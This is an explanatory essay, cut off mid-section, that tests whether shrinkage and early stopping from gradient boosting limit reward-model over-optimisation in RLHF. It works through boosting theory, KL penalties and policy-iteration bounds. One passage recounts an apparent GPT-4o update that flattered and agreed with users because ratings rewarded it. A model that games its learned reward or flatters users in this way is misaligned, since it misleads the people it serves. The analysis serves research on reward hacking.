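# Learning-rate shrinkage in gradient boosting as a brake on over-optimising a learned reward in RLHF: does the analogy hold?

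## Gradient boosting, RLHF and the proposed analogy

Gradient boosting is a machine-learning method that builds a predictor by adding up many small corrections, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's choices between pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict those choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Both methods improve a score that only approximates what their users want, and past some point the results can get worse for users while the score keeps improving. In gradient boosting, practitioners use a simple remedy, which is to scale down each correction and stop training before the score is as good as it could be. RLHF also proceeds by many small steps, so one might expect the same remedy to work there.

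### How gradient boosting works

The task is ordinary prediction. There is a sample of inputs x with known labels y, and the aim is a function F that predicts the labels of new inputs. The statistician Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, set out a general form of the method. With squared error as the loss, it goes like this:

1. Predict the same number for every input, namely the mean of the labels.
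2. Subtract the predictions from the labels. The differences are the residuals.
3. Fit a small decision tree to the residuals. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups by yes-or-no questions and assigns one number to each group.
4. Multiply the tree's output by a factor ν between 0 and 1, and add the result to the predictions.
5. Go back to step 2, for as many rounds as desired.

In symbols, Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + ν·hₘ(x), where hₘ is the tree from round m. Friedman calls the scaling by ν "shrinkage", and ν is also called the learning rate.

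In a small example, the inputs are x = 1, 2 and 3, their labels are 12, 36 and 72, each tree can split only once, and the learning rate ν is 0.5. The mean label is 40.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 12 | 36 | 72 |
| Starting prediction | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Residual | −28 | −4 | +32 |
| Output of first tree | −16 | −16 | +32 |
| Prediction after round one | 32 | 32 | 56 |
| Residual | −20 | +4 | +16 |
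| Output of second tree | −20 | +10 | +10 |
| Prediction after round two | 22 | 37 | 61 |
| Residual | −10 | −1 | +11 |

The first tree can separate x = 3 from the other inputs, which leaves a squared error of 288 in the residuals, or separate x = 1, which leaves 648. It therefore separates x = 3 and gives each group its average residual. Half of that output is added to the predictions. This changes the residuals, so the second tree does better by separating x = 1. The sum of squared residuals falls from 1,824 to 672 after the first round and to 222 after the second.

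If the loss on one example is ½(y − F)², its derivative with respect to the prediction F is −(y − F), so the residual y − F is the negative gradient, the direction in which the loss falls fastest. For other losses, Friedman fits each tree to the negative gradient instead of the residual. Boosting is therefore a form of gradient descent that changes the prediction function directly instead of adjusting a fixed set of parameters.

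Given enough rounds, the trees in the example will reproduce all three labels almost exactly. But real labels contain noise, and the later trees overfit, meaning that they fit the noise of one particular sample. As Friedman describes it, reducing the loss on the training data beyond some point stops reducing the loss on the wider population, and often begins to raise it. Early stopping means ending the procedure before the training loss reaches its minimum. Practitioners usually choose the round by measuring the error on labelled examples held out of training.

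### How RLHF works

No formula measures how helpful an answer is, and a person needs time and care to judge it properly. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives this as the reason for training a model to predict people's preferences and optimising for the preferences it predicts instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), divides the standard procedure into three stages.

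In the first stage of RLHF, a pretrained language model learns to imitate answers written by people. The resulting policy is a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. It is the starting point for the later stages and also serves as the reference policy.

The second stage collects comparisons. In one record from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements of language models, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and this is the preferred answer. A reward model r, usually a language model whose last layer now produces a single number, learns from many such records. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

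P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every answer's score does not change the probabilities. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The fitted score is the proxy reward. It stands in for the gold reward, which is people's real judgement or, in an experiment, a substitute for that judgement.

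In the third stage, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. The updated policy then generates a new batch of answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating this as supervised learning with a different loss, because the policy's training data come from its own current distribution.

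Two brakes usually apply during the third stage. PPO imposes a per-step limit, which bounds how far the policy may move from its most recent version. The other brake is the KL penalty, a charge for distance from the reference policy. The distance in question is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy P and a reference policy Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y) / Q(y)),

summed over the possible answers y and measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. A trained policy that gives A 0.9 and B 0.1 has a divergence of 0.9·ln(1.8) + 0.1·ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. With the roles of the two policies swapped, the figure is 0.51, so this is not a distance in the everyday sense. A policy that always answers A stands at ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

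The training objective is then the expected proxy reward minus τ times this divergence, so a larger τ penalises divergence more heavily. If A scores 1, B scores 0 and τ = 0.5, the reference policy achieves 0.5, the policy that gives A 0.9 achieves 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72, and the policy that always answers A achieves 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives A a probability of about 88%.

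### Overfitting and over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means raising the proxy reward past the point where the gold reward begins to fall. On a graph it looks much like overfitting, since one curve keeps improving while another starts to get worse. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, distinguishes the two by what the curves measure. In overfitting, both curves measure the same task on different portions of data. In over-optimisation, the policy does get better at what the reward model scores, even on new prompts, but the score was an imperfect measure from the start.

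An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 illustrates the difference. Lambert recounts in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that the updated model endorsed nearly anything its users said, and that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Its reward had included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had outweighed the other signals. The model did well on offline benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it. Expert testers had remarked that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery. Collecting more ratings would probably not have exposed the fault, because users were rating the flattery highly.

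A reward model can fit the comparisons well and still offer little protection against over-optimisation. Suppose it scores 999 out of every 1,000 answers correctly and overrates the last one by 3 points. Its average error is only 0.003, but a policy optimised for the highest score will settle on the overrated answer if the 3 points are enough to put it on top. Liu and colleagues make the more general point that the error matters at the answers optimisation selects. They add that the policy may come to favour answers that were rare in the comparison data or missing from it, so accuracy on held-out comparisons does not show that the reward model is accurate on those answers. In boosting, by contrast, a held-out sample is a reliable way to detect overfitting because it comes from the population the predictor will face.

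The two failures are still connected. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) remarks in passing that overfitting can be thought of as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In overfitting, the measure is the score on a finite sample, and the real objective includes performance beyond that sample. This is the best link available between boosting and RLHF, but it supports the analogy less than it seems to. Even if overfitting and over-optimisation are both instances of Goodhart's law, a treatment that works on one may depend on something peculiar to it.

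The same paper gives a reason to worry about that. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, a fraction of a point of gold reward. That fraction is the gold reward's variance divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances, or one half if the two are equal. The gold reward therefore rises more slowly than the proxy, but it never falls. In Gao and colleagues' experiments it did eventually fall, so they attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. In their example, longer answers were always better in the comparison data, so the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

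Ordinary overfitting can occur in the second stage of RLHF, where a reward model is fitted to a finite set of comparisons. This is supervised learning, and early stopping helps for the usual reasons. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) analyses why one or two passes over the comparisons work well, using a simplified setting in which every answer has its own score and all scores start equal. After one gradient step, the differences between answers' scores are proportional to the differences in their wins minus losses. An answer that won its only comparison has a net count of +1, and an answer that won 60 out of 80 has +40. If fitting continued to the end, the first answer's score would rise without limit, because no finite score makes a win certain under the Bradley-Terry formula. Stopping early therefore prevents rarely seen answers from getting extreme scores. But this applies to fitting the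 reward model, whereas the proposed analogy concerns the policy.

### The argument in four premises

Set out as an argument, the analogy runs as follows.

1. Gradient boosting overfits because it pursues a finite-sample stand-in, the training loss, too far.
2. Small steps and early stopping limit this overfitting, and curvature explains why.
3. RLHF also pursues a stand-in, the proxy reward, by repeated steps.
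4. Whatever makes the remedy work in boosting is present in RLHF.

Therefore, small steps and early stopping limit over-optimisation in RLHF.

Nobody appears to have published this argument in full, though its parts have appeared separately. The closest work combines boosting with reinforcement learning for engineering purposes. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Methods* (2018) describes the combination as having "an intuitive appeal" and fits each new tree to the gradient of a policy. Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal (2024), in *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, went much further and built PPO on boosted trees. At each iteration their program collects experience, computes how the policy's outputs should change to earn more reward, fits a tree to that change, and adds the tree multiplied by a learning rate. They tested it on control problems, simulated football and grid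 worlds. The reward in those tasks comes from the environment, not from a learned model of preferences, so the experiments have no bearing on over-optimising a learned reward.

They do bear on premise (3). Fuhrer and colleagues use Friedman's update with a policy gradient in place of the residual, which shows that the likeness between the methods is more than verbal. They also note that standard boosting software assumes a fixed dataset with fixed labels, whereas in reinforcement learning both the situations and the reward signals change as the policy changes.

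Premise (1) is close to Friedman's own account of overfitting and needs little defence. Premise (2) combines an experimental finding with a less well-supported explanation. Friedman himself reported the finding, that shrinkage and a well-chosen stopping point improve boosted predictors. The explanation relies on curvature, the second derivative of the objective. A gradient gives a straight-line estimate of how a step will change the objective, and curvature determines how quickly that estimate becomes inaccurate as the step grows, so the estimate is more accurate for smaller steps. Friedman does not give this explanation. He called the reason for shrinkage's success "less clear" and left it under investigation.

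Premise (4) is the hidden premise, and without it the first three do not entail the conclusion. For example, an engineer heats a room until the thermometer reads 20 degrees, but the thermometer reads 3 degrees low. She is pursuing a stand-in by repeated steps, as (3) describes. The room ends up at 23 whether she raises the heat by two degrees at a time or by half a degree. Stopping early would help her, but only if she had some way other than that thermometer to know when to stop. Early stopping can therefore help where small steps do not, so an argument for that half of the conclusion does not establish the other half.

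The meaning of premise (4) depends on why the remedy works in boosting. If it works because of curvature, then (4) means that curvature also makes the proxy reward diverge from the gold reward. The remedy may instead work because early trees capture patterns common to the sample and the population, while later trees mostly capture noise. In that case, (4) requires the early gains in proxy reward to be the genuine ones, and it doesn't directly support small steps.

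## Shrinkage and early stopping in gradient boosting

The finding behind premise (2), that small steps and early stopping limit overfitting in boosting, comes from a simulation in Friedman's original paper, and later experience supports it. Small steps help for a different reason than early stopping does, and that reason became clear only later.

### Friedman's simulation

Friedman used artificial data, so he knew the true function and could measure how far each predictor was from it. Each input was a list of ten normally distributed numbers. The true function was a sum of twenty bell-shaped bumps in random places, and the labels contained normal noise about half as large as the function's variation. He trained on 5,000 points, using trees with 11 leaves (the groups into which a tree sorts its inputs), and measured the error on another 10,000. An error of 1 means the predictor is no closer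 to the true function than the best constant, and 0 means it is exact. The results below are for squared-error loss.

| ν | Best round | Lowest error | ν × best round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.48 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 0.40 | 21.5 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 0.34 | 19.3 |
| 0.125 | 146 | 0.32 | 18.3 |
| 0.06 | 326 | 0.32 | 19.6 |
| 0.03 | 855 | 0.32 | 25.7 |

Shrinkage slows boosting down, but it also reduces the lowest error that boosting reaches. As ν falls by a factor of 33, the best round grows roughly in proportion to 1/ν (multiplied by ν, it stays between 15 and 26), while the lowest error falls by a third. If shrinkage only slowed boosting down, ten rounds at ν = 0.1 would be equivalent to one round at ν = 1, and the lowest error would be the same in every row. Nearly all of the gain comes by ν = 0.125, and smaller values need hundreds of extra rounds for no visible improvement.

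With absolute error as the loss, the lowest error fell further, from 0.57 to 0.35, but ν times the best round ranged from 9.5 to 38, so the steady product in the table is not a general rule. In Friedman's classification version, the share of misclassified points fell from 11.1% at ν = 1 to 9.4% at ν = 0.06. That share kept falling well after the likelihood of the labels, which training optimises, had peaked on new data. So even in boosting, the right time to stop depends on which kind of error matters to the user.

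Later users also favoured small values of ν. Ridgeway (2012), in *Generalized Boosted Models*, a guide to a widely used boosting program, reports that smaller values almost always predict better, with diminishing returns. He usually sets ν between 0.001 and 0.01 and runs 3,000 to 10,000 rounds. At these values the error stays near its minimum for many rounds, so stopping a little late does little harm. He recommends choosing the stopping point by cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn and which did best in his comparison across 13 datasets. Bühlmann and Hothorn (2007), in *Boosting Algorithms*, consider the exact value of ν unimportant as long as it is small, for example 0.1. More recently, *Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) applies boosting to a different statistical problem and sets ν to 0.01, citing Friedman's result.

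Friedman also tried shrinking the predictor only once, at the end. He ran boosting with full steps for M rounds and then pulled the finished predictor towards the mean label ȳ:

F(x) = ȳ + ν·(F_M(x) − ȳ)

Friedman calls this global shrinkage, and the usual method incremental shrinkage. He reported that global shrinkage brought "at best marginal improvement", but did not print the figures, and he called the success of incremental shrinkage a "mystery". Both methods make predictions less extreme, but only incremental shrinkage changes the residuals that later trees fit, so its advantage must come through those trees.

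### When only the total step size matters

An experiment in *Boosting with Early Stopping* (Zhang and Yu, 2005) seems to conflict with Friedman's table. The input was a single number between 0 and 1, and the label was +1 or −1. The probability of +1 rose and fell three times across the interval, and the best possible classifier would be wrong a quarter of the time. Zhang and Yu used 100 training examples, squared-error loss and trees with a single split. One version of boosting always took the step that reduced the training loss most, while the others capped the step size at a fixed value. When Zhang and Yu plotted the error on new data against the total step size, the versions behaved in a "quite similar" way. On this evidence, several small steps have much the same effect on that error as one large step of equal total length.

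Zhang and Yu aimed to check their own convergence analysis, in which total step size measures progress better than the number of rounds does. They cite Friedman's work on whether smaller steps improve prediction and say that they will not reinvestigate that question.

Their other experiments illustrate early stopping. With a target that rose and fell twice, the predictor had roughly the right shape after 32 rounds but looked random after 1,024, although the training error had kept falling. With more training data, the best stopping point came later and stopping late did less harm. More complicated targets also needed longer training.

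For linear base learners, simple algebra shows why total step size should be nearly all that matters. A base learner is the model that boosting fits in each round, such as a tree. It is linear if each prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. A smoothing spline, which fits a smooth curve to scattered points, is linear. Dombry and Esstafa (2021) analyse the linear case in detail in *Behavior of linear L2-boosting algorithms in the vanishing learning rate asymptotic*.

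Let y be the list of training labels after subtracting their mean, and let Fₘ be the list of predictions after m rounds, also measured from the mean. Let S be the matrix that turns a list of residuals into the base learner's output. Each round adds a fraction ν of that output:

Fₘ₊₁ = Fₘ + νS(y − Fₘ)

Subtracting both sides from y gives

y − Fₘ₊₁ = (I − νS)(y − Fₘ),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. Every round therefore multiplies the residuals by the same matrix. The starting prediction F₀ is zero, so the residuals after m rounds are (I − νS)ᵐ y, and

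Fₘ = (I − (I − νS)ᵐ) y.

If S is symmetric, the labels can be written as a sum of orthogonal patterns, each an eigenvector of S. When the base learner is fitted to one of these patterns, it returns the pattern multiplied by its eigenvalue μ. Each round of boosting therefore leaves a fraction 1 − νμ of the pattern's residual, and the share fitted after m rounds is 1 − (1 − νμ)ᵐ. With ν = 0.1, stopping after 20 rounds fits 88% of a pattern with eigenvalue 1 (1 − 0.9²⁰) but only 18% of a pattern with eigenvalue 0.1 (1 − 0.99²⁰).

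That is an advantage if the second pattern is mostly noise. Suppose that a pattern has true size a, that noise adds a random amount with variance σ², and that boosting fits a share φ of the result. The expected squared error is

(1 − φ)²a² + φ²σ².

The first term is the squared bias from leaving out some of the signal, and the second is the variance from letting in some of the noise. For example, suppose σ² is 1 and there are two patterns, a strong one of true size 3 and a weak one of true size 0.3. The table gives the expected error over both.

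| | No rounds | 20 rounds | Complete fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pattern has eigenvalue 1, weak pattern 0.1 | 9.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Strong pattern has eigenvalue 0.1, weak pattern 1 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.0 |

In the first row, stopping after 20 rounds gives half the error of a complete fit. In the second row, it gives more than three times the error of a complete fit, because most of what boosting has not yet fitted is signal. Early stopping works when the base learner fits real structure faster than it fits noise. A smoothing spline has large eigenvalues for smooth patterns and small ones for jagged patterns, so it suits data whose true curve is smooth. This match does not depend on the step size.

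The formula also shows why boosting overfits slowly. Bühlmann and Hothorn explain that the squared bias falls exponentially with the number of rounds, while the variance grows by exponentially smaller amounts each round. In the example, each pattern contributes a variance of at most 1, however long boosting runs.

Step size makes little difference in the linear case. The next table keeps ν times the number of rounds at 2 and varies ν.

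| ν | Rounds | Share fitted, eigenvalue 1 | Share fitted, eigenvalue 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 19.0% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 93.8% | 18.5% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 87.8% | 18.2% |
| 0.01 | 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% |
| Limit as ν → 0 | | 86.5% | 18.1% |

As ν approaches 0 with νm fixed at t, (1 − νμ)ᵐ approaches e^(−μt). Dombry and Esstafa prove that the whole predictor converges too, and on the training points the limit is (I − e^(−tS)) y. Once ν is small, making it ten times smaller only slows boosting down, so that it takes ten times as many rounds to reach almost the same predictor.

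Small steps also can't fix a base learner whose corrections go the wrong way. *Recursive Bias Estimation and L2 Boosting* (2008) reports that repeated fitting diverges for some common smoothing methods. In the formula, this happens if S has a negative eigenvalue. With μ = −0.1 and ν = 0.1, the residual grows by 1% each round and is 7.3 times its original size after 200 rounds. With ν = 0.01, it takes 2,000 rounds to grow by about the same factor. A smaller step size therefore only delays the growth, though early stopping would limit it.

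### Why smaller steps help with trees

Trees are not linear base learners, because the labels influence where the splits go. In effect the matrix S changes from round to round, and the size of one step affects which tree comes next.

The three-point example in the previous section shows how this happens. With ν = 0.5, the first tree separated x = 3 and the second separated x = 1, and the same happens at ν = 1. At ν = 0.1, the first step changes the residuals so little that the second tree also separates x = 3, which leaves a squared error of 288, against 487 for separating x = 1. The third tree makes the same split. By the fourth round, separating x = 1 leaves only 264, so the tree makes that split instead.

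With extremely small steps, boosting would switch from the first split to the second just when the two became equally good, which is when ν times the number of rounds reaches about 0.29. At ν = 0.1, it switches at 0.3. At ν = 1, it cannot switch before 1, and by then it has put much more weight on the first split than necessary. Global shrinkage does not correct this, because it only scales down the trees that full steps have already selected.

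If the loss were linear, the residuals would never change and the first split would remain the best one. Because the loss is curved, each correction reduces the benefit of repeating it, and a large step can go past the point where another split becomes better. This affects how well boosting follows the training loss, but it does not explain why the training loss and the error on new data diverge.

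Statisticians have compared boosting with very small steps to the lasso, a standard method for preventing overfitting. When a predictor is a weighted sum of many simple functions, the lasso chooses the weights that minimise the squared error while keeping the sum of their absolute values below some bound. Raising the bound from zero produces a path of predictors, from a constant to a close fit. Boosting with very small steps also produces a path. Hastie (2007), in *Comment*, describes how one function's weight grows until a second function becomes equally useful, then both weights grow together until a third joins them. Tibshirani (2015), in *A General Framework for Fast Stagewise Algorithms*, reviews the known results on when the two paths coincide, which they do if no weight on the lasso path ever moves back towards zero as the bound rises.

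On this account, early stopping picks a point on the path, and small steps keep boosting close to the path. A diagram in Telgarsky's *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting* (2013) shows full steps far overshooting such a path, while slightly shrunken steps stay near it.

The condition for the boosting and lasso paths to coincide often fails. *A New Perspective on Boosting in Linear Regression* (Freund, Grigas and Mazumder, 2015) compares the paths on prostate cancer data. They looked alike with 98 patients and 8 predictors, but differed with 10 patients and 44 predictors. According to Tibshirani, small-step boosting predicts about as well as the lasso in simulations even when the paths are very different, and no theory yet explains this. Resemblance to the lasso therefore cannot fully explain why shrinkage works.

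In *A Conversation with Jerry Friedman* (Fisher, 2015), Friedman recalls that his student Bogdan Popescu found that shrinkage affects only the variance of the predictor, not its bias. Averaging could explain this. At ν = 0.01, a hundred successive trees fit nearly the same residuals and together contribute about as much as one full tree. If those trees differ from one another, their combined contribution behaves like an average, which varies less than a single tree.

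Dombry and Duchamps (2021), in *Infinitesimal gradient boosting*, made this idea precise for a modified kind of tree. Ordinary trees are unstable because a small change in the residuals can alter the first split and with it the whole tree. Dombry and Duchamps therefore used trees that choose at random among several proposed splits, favouring the better ones, and proved that boosting these trees has a well-defined limit as ν goes to zero. Their *A large-sample theory for infinitesimal gradient boosting* (2023) notes that each tiny step in this limit follows the average of infinitely many randomised trees. *A functional central limit theorem for kernel gradient flow* (2026) studies the limit's random fluctuations. But the trees in Friedman's 2001 simulation involved no random choices, so this averaging cannot explain his table. Any reduction in variance there would have to come from small steps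 spreading weight over splits of similar merit, whereas a full step would commit to the split that happened to fit the sample best.

For classification, a separate explanation is based on margins. If the label y is +1 or −1, the margin of an example is y·F(x) divided by the sum of the absolute weights in the predictor. It is positive if the predictor classifies the example correctly, and larger if the base learners agree more strongly. Theory links large margins on the training data to better predictions on new data. Telgarsky showed that in AdaBoost, an early boosting algorithm for classification, and close variants of it, scaling down the steps brings the smallest margin close to its largest possible value, provided some combination of the base learners classifies every training example correctly. For one choice of step, his bound guarantees a fraction of that value that approaches 1 −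 ν/2 as the rounds accumulate, which is half at ν = 1 and 95% at ν = 0.1. The argument does not cover Friedman's table, which concerns numerical prediction. It also does not support early stopping, because the guarantee improves the longer boosting runs.

The importance of tree selection may explain how Friedman's results and those of Zhang and Yu could both be right. A one-split tree on a single input with 100 training points has only about 100 places to split, so a later round can easily return to the same place and undo part of an earlier step. Hastie gives a similar example, with 50 step functions of one input, in which boosting with very small steps follows the lasso path exactly. An 11-leaf tree on ten inputs makes ten splits, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. Later rounds are therefore unlikely to produce the same tree again and correct its weight, which makes a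 full step in the wrong direction harder to reverse.

Friedman also multiplied every step by ν, whereas Zhang and Yu set a maximum step size. That maximum has no effect once the best available step is smaller, so their capped and uncapped versions may have taken similar steps by the time overfitting began. Zhang and Yu measured total step size by adding up the actual sizes of the corrections, whereas ν times the number of rounds ignores that later trees usually make smaller corrections. The disagreement is confined to large steps, because Friedman's errors hardly change below ν = 0.125. A direct test would scale the steps of large trees by different values of ν and plot the error against total step size, which neither Friedman nor Zhang and Yu did.

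## The curvature argument in boosting and in policy optimisation

Premise (2) uses curvature to explain why small steps limit overfitting. Zhang and Yu give the fullest version of that explanation, a convergence theorem for boosting in which curvature determines the penalty for each step. Policy optimisation has theorems of much the same form. Both kinds of theorem concern progress on the objective being optimised. Whether they also have implications for overfitting or over-optimisation depends on the other terms in the bound.

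### The gain and cost of one boosting step

Zhang and Yu assume a convex training loss, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Let A(F) be the loss of the current predictor F, and suppose boosting adds a base learner g with step size h. (Here h is a number, not a tree.) The second derivative limits the error of the gradient's straight-line, or first-order, estimate:

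A(F + hg) ≤ A(F) + h × (slope of the loss along g) + h²M/2

M is an upper bound on the loss's second derivative in the direction of any base learner. For the loss ½(y − F)², averaged over the examples, M is 1 if each base learner's mean squared output is 1. For logistic loss, M is ¼ if the base learners' outputs lie between −1 and 1.

The slope is negative if g helps. Zhang and Yu find how steep it must be by comparing F with any other predictor G built from the same base learners.

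1. Let D be the amount by which the loss of F exceeds the loss of G.
2. Let B be the total weight of G, meaning the sum of the absolute weights on its base learners. If boosting started from zero, the total weight of F is at most s, the total step size so far.
3. Adding base learners with a total weight of at most s + B therefore turns F into G.
4. Because the loss is convex, the first-order estimate for that whole move is a fall of at least D.
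5. At least one of the base learners involved must then offer an estimated fall of D/(s + B) per unit of weight. Boosting looks for the best base learner, so it does at least as well as this.

If D′ is the excess loss after the step, then

D′ ≤ D − hD/(s + B) + h²M/2.

The gain is proportional to h and the curvature penalty to h². Suppose that D and M are both 1, B is 5, and boosting has just started, so s is 0. A step of 1 has a first-order gain of 0.2 and a penalty of up to 0.5, so the bound does not guarantee progress. A step of 0.1 has a gain of 0.02 and a penalty of at most 0.005. A step of 0.01 has a gain of 0.002 and a penalty of at most 0.00005.

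These penalties are worst cases. Zhang and Yu's algorithm searches for the best step up to the maximum h and can choose a step of zero, so with an exact search the training loss never rises. A large h can still weaken the guarantee on how fast the loss falls.

### Adding up the steps

Applying the inequality repeatedly gives a bound on the excess loss after any number of steps:

final excess ≤ B/(s + B) × initial excess + accumulated curvature costs,

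where s is now the total step size at the end. The first term depends only on total step size. If B is 5 and s is 10, it is a third of the initial excess, whether boosting took ten steps or a thousand. The curvature costs do depend on the number of steps. Covering a distance s in steps of size h takes s/h steps, each costing at most h²M/2, which adds up to shM/2. The table shows the result for a total step size of 10 and M = 1.

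| Step size | Number of steps | Cost per step | Sum of costs | Sum weighted as in the bound, B = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The weighted sum is smaller because each later step removes a share of the remaining excess, including any that curvature caused earlier. Either way, steps a tenth of the size reduce curvature's contribution to about a tenth.

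Zhang and Yu prove that the training loss approaches the lowest value available to any combination of the base learners if the maximum step sizes satisfy two conditions:

h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … = ∞ and h₁² + h₂² + h₃² + … < ∞

The first condition lets boosting move as far as it needs to, so B/(s + B) shrinks to zero for every G. Steps of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on would violate it, because their total never exceeds 1.65 and a good predictor may lie further away. The second condition keeps the sum of the curvature terms finite. The early terms then fade as their weights shrink, and the later ones add up to less and less. In most of their experiments, Zhang and Yu capped the i-th step at i^(−2/3), which satisfies both conditions because the steps add up to infinity but their squares add up to only about 3.6.

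A constant step size h, as in Friedman's method, violates the second condition if boosting runs forever. Zhang and Yu therefore consider a series of runs, each longer than the last and with a smaller h, which stays constant within the run. The loss approaches its minimum if the number of rounds times h goes to infinity while the number of rounds times h² goes to zero. They present this result as a justification for making the steps as small as possible.

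Their appendix shows that explicit limits are not always necessary. With squared-error loss and base learners scaled so that their squared outputs average 1, the best step along a base learner reduces the loss by exactly half the square of the step. In the three-point example from the first section, a full step along the first tree has size √512 (about 22.6) on this scale and lowers the loss from 304 to 48, a fall of 256, which is half of 512. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the squares of all the steps cannot add up to more than twice the initial loss. Full-step boosting therefore satisfies the second condition automatically, and it also reaches the minimum of the training loss. Yet full steps gave Friedman his worst predictions on new data, so convergence on the training loss can't explain why smaller steps did better in his table.

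The theorem also leaves out some losses for which shrinkage works. Zhang and Yu require the loss to have a second derivative, and note that their technique does not directly handle losses whose slope jumps. Absolute error is such a loss, since its slope jumps between −1 and +1. Shrinkage lowered the error in Friedman's experiments with that loss too.

### Overfitting and total step size

Zhang and Yu combine the convergence result with a bound on overfitting. The combined bound is simplest for logistic loss. Suppose there are n training examples, boosting starts from zero, and it stops at total step size s after steps of at most h. On average over training samples, the loss on new data is then at most

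(loss of G on new data) + 2sR + (B + 1)/√n + B/(B + s) + sh,

for any comparison predictor G with total weight B. The terms after the first have different origins:

- 2sR limits the gap between the training loss and the loss on new data, which is the overfitting.
- (B + 1)/√n allows for chance in how well G itself does on the training sample.
- B/(B + s) is the excess training loss that remains because boosting has not travelled further.
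- sh is the accumulated curvature cost.

R is the Rademacher complexity of the base learners, which measures how well the best of them can match labels assigned by coin flips. A predictor with total weight s is at most s times a weighted average of base learners, and an average cannot match random labels better than its best member, so the predictor's capacity to fit noise is at most sR. Multiplying by 2 and by the steepest slope of the loss, which is 1 for logistic loss, gives 2sR. The derivation does not use the loss's second derivative, so this term would be the same if the loss had no curvature.

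For small trees and many other base learners, R is at most C/√n for some constant C. If h is at most 1/√n, the curvature term is at most s/√n, and the two terms together are at most (2C + 1)s/√n. The published theorem gives this combined bound, so the overfitting and curvature terms appear separately only in the proof.

The next table uses a million training examples, C = 1 and B = 5.

| Total step size | Overfitting | Chance in G | Unfinished fitting | Curvature, h = 0.001 | Sum | Sum with h = 0.00001 |
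|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.521 | 0.516 |
| 45 | 0.090 | 0.006 | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.241 | 0.196 |
| 495 | 0.990 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.495 | 1.501 | 1.011 |

Making the steps a hundred times smaller almost eliminates the curvature penalty but doesn't reduce the 0.990 in the last row, which comes from moving too far. Stopping at 45 instead of 495 removes nine tenths of that 0.990. In this analysis, small steps protect the optimisation of the training loss, and limiting total movement reduces overfitting.

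Small steps can still help with new data indirectly, because they guarantee a lower training loss for the same total step size, and so for the same allowance for overfitting. This is the most support the curvature argument gives premise (2). Small steps reduce training loss more efficiently, but they don't narrow the gap between training loss and loss on new data.

How far boosting can safely go also depends on the slope of the loss. Zhang and Yu show that boosting approaches the best possible predictor as the sample size n grows if the total step size also keeps growing, but slowly enough. The total step size must grow more slowly than n^(1/2) with logistic loss, n^(1/4) with squared error, and log n with AdaBoost's exponential loss. The limit is strictest for the exponential loss because that loss becomes extremely steep for confident mistakes.

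The bound is crude, as Zhang and Yu acknowledge. In their experiments, cross-validation stopped boosting later than the theoretical rule did and gave better predictions. The overfitting term also covers every predictor with a total weight of s or less, regardless of how boosting reached it, so it cannot capture the effect described in the previous section, in which smaller steps lead boosting to choose different trees. That effect still explains Friedman's table better than curvature does.

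### The same trade-off for policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state can be the text so far and the action can be the next token (a word or piece of a word). Actions affect later states, so it is hard to predict how a change in the policy will affect the total reward.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem with an algorithm called conservative policy iteration. It relies on the advantage of an action, which is how much better that action is than the current policy's average choice in the same state, if the agent follows the current policy afterwards. The algorithm finds a candidate policy π′ that tends to choose actions with large advantages. It then mixes a little of π′ into the current policy π:

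π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′

The agent now follows π′ with probability α at each step and π the rest of the time. Let 𝔸 be the average advantage of π′ over the states that π visits, and let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. To first order, the expected reward rises by α𝔸/(1 − γ).

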